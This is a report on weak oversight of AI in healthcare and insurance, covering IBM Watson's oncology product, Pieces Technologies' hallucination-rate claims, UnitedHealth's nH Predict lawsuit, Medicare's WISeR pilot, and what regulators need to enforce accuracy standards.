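Training on invented patients can be defended, because old records reflect treatments that doctors no longer use, but hospitals needed to know that the patients were invented to decide how much weight to give the advice. IBM's managers had the slides for a year while the company kept promoting the product, and the public learned of the problems from a leak.

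IBM replied that it had improved the software in response to customer feedback and new evidence. The FDA had not reviewed the product before sale, and no regulator is known to have ordered a correction in response to the slides. IBM later discontinued the product and in 2022 sold much of its Watson Health business. The internal record was good enough to diagnose the fault, but customers could use it only after someone broke confidentiality.

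### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that used generative AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals gave Pieces patient data. The company reported in its marketing a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that the AI makes up.

The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces settled in September 2024 but denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its error rate accurately. The attorney general did not publish the company's test data, so outsiders still can't tell who was right.

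A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. A company can save time by having people read only the summaries that software flags as suspicious, but the result then depends on what the software overlooks, and a hospital could judge that only if it knew the method.

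The settlement addressed that gap by requiring Pieces, if it advertises such a figure, to explain what the figure means and how it calculated it, or to have an independent auditor confirm the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known and reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. The settlement lasts five years and included no fine. It doesn't set a maximum error rate, so Pieces could comply by publishing a much worse figure with an honest explanation.

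### nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool, which compares each patient with about six million others in a database, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

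The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families allege that the company used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors to refuse care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Posts about the case often call this a "90% error rate", but the figure covers only refusals that patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, and the people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The figures are a good reason to audit a random sample of refusals to estimate the actual error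 rate.

Potter, citing STAT, reports that the company's internal records set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that employees who missed it could be disciplined. Patients had received a policy document that said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but let the families sue over that promise.

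The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March sets out what UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs:

| Must hand over | May withhold |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals, and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Papers of the company's AI Review Board about the tool, and the members' names | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
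| Government investigations of AI in decisions on care after hospital | Records of other government investigations |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for staff who recommend such care, from November 2017 | Discipline records for all other naviHealth staff |
| Savings the company expected on this care | Its overall revenue and profits |

UnitedHealth objected to handing over anything from before July 2019, when it says it began using the tool. The court disagreed because the plaintiffs need to compare practice before and after that date. It cited a Senate investigation that found the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change.

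The court let UnitedHealth withhold the source code because the remaining claims are about who made the decisions. That limit is sensible for a contract case, but it means the families could win without anyone outside the company learning how accurate nH Predict is. Material the parties exchange in a US lawsuit also usually stays confidential unless it becomes evidence, so other patients may not see it for years.

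UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, to collect records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. It then sought to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop customers from suing over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the defence came too late, and cited an earlier case in which the doctrine did not protect a company that had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. What UnitedHealth told Medicare about nH Predict could therefore become important.

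On 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to sue on behalf of all affected patients. Under that schedule, the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may have moved, since the judge has asked both sides to propose new ones. Three years after the families sued, no court has decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

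### Medicare's pilot

WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI in advance approval, began in January 2026 and covers 13 services, such as steroid injections into the spine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued for records in March and published about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 further pages on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

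Newsweek's Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes the compliance letters in that release, which Medicare's agency, CMS, had sent to four of the six companies:

| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit was three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
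| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Technical faults after a late start, which did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extension | No written reply in the release |

In the earlier records, one request went unanswered for 83 days, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. The companies lose their share of the savings from a refusal if the patient wins on appeal. CMS says that quality scores also limit the incentive to refuse care, but a poor score cuts the payment rate by only 5% to 10%.

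About a month before launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept the launch date, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Even so, doctors in Ohio complained in March that patients were waiting in pain, some for more than a month.

These records are strong evidence that the launch was rushed, but they provide little evidence about the AI itself. EFF had asked for any tests of accuracy, bias or invented statements, but its case page lists no such results among the released documents, which include contracts, status reports, an audit guide and the applications of 66 companies. Hanson also points out that the letters don't establish whether anyone lost care they needed. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for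 approval alone, which shows delays but doesn't show whether the decisions were wrong.

The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) traces the Texas approval rates, 62% at first and 84% after human review, to a Washington Post analysis that EFF cited in its March complaint. The rates did not come from the released records. Because the analysis predates the complaint, they can cover only the pilot's first months.

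The letters had consequences. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). But the public could not follow most of this at the time. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal of the pilot, three months before EFF could publish the letters. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, unless Congress cuts off its funding.

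### What enforcement needs besides disclosure

An overseer needs a legal standard to hold the company to. CMS could easily enforce the three-day limit because checking compliance only required counting days. It had no comparable number for wrong refusals, so in its letter to Virtix it could only raise questions about a pattern. Texas had a law against deceptive claims, and the families suing UnitedHealth have a contract, but neither the law nor the contract sets a required level of accuracy.

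Device law sets no limit on missed cases either, so in practice a regulator would start from what the developer promised. If the instructions say that version 1.5 caught 90 of 100 untreated cases on portable X-rays, a hospital that finds 50 of 100 has a strong complaint. The complaint is weaker if the instructions say only that the tool is "highly accurate", because the developer can dispute what that meant. Regulators could strengthen their position by making the developer state, before sale, how poor a result would lead it to withdraw the tool.

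Regulators also need people to read the evidence. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, few of which concern AI. Software can sort them, but an investigator still has to request the logs and understand them. CMS learned of many problems from weekly status reports by the contractors that normally process Medicare claims, which had the data and a reason to look for problems. A hospital regulator could similarly pay a few large hospitals to monitor widely used tools and report every month.

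Finally, regulators need the power to stop a system from being used. Under the MDR, national authorities can order a manufacturer to correct, restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous device, and can act themselves if it doesn't comply. The FDA can also order a recall, though companies nearly always act voluntarily first. The UK National Commission wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers. CMS's threat to withhold Innovaccer's payments puts pressure on the company but doesn't help patients whose requests are already late.

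Hospitals can usually act faster than any regulator, and Article 26 of the AI Act will require them to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. Suspension is only realistic if the hospital can work without the system. A radiology department that has relied on the X-ray tool's queue for two years may no longer have enough staff to read urgent images promptly without it. The department should occasionally practise working for a day without the tool, and its contract should let it return to an earlier version, or stop paying, while the developer investigates.
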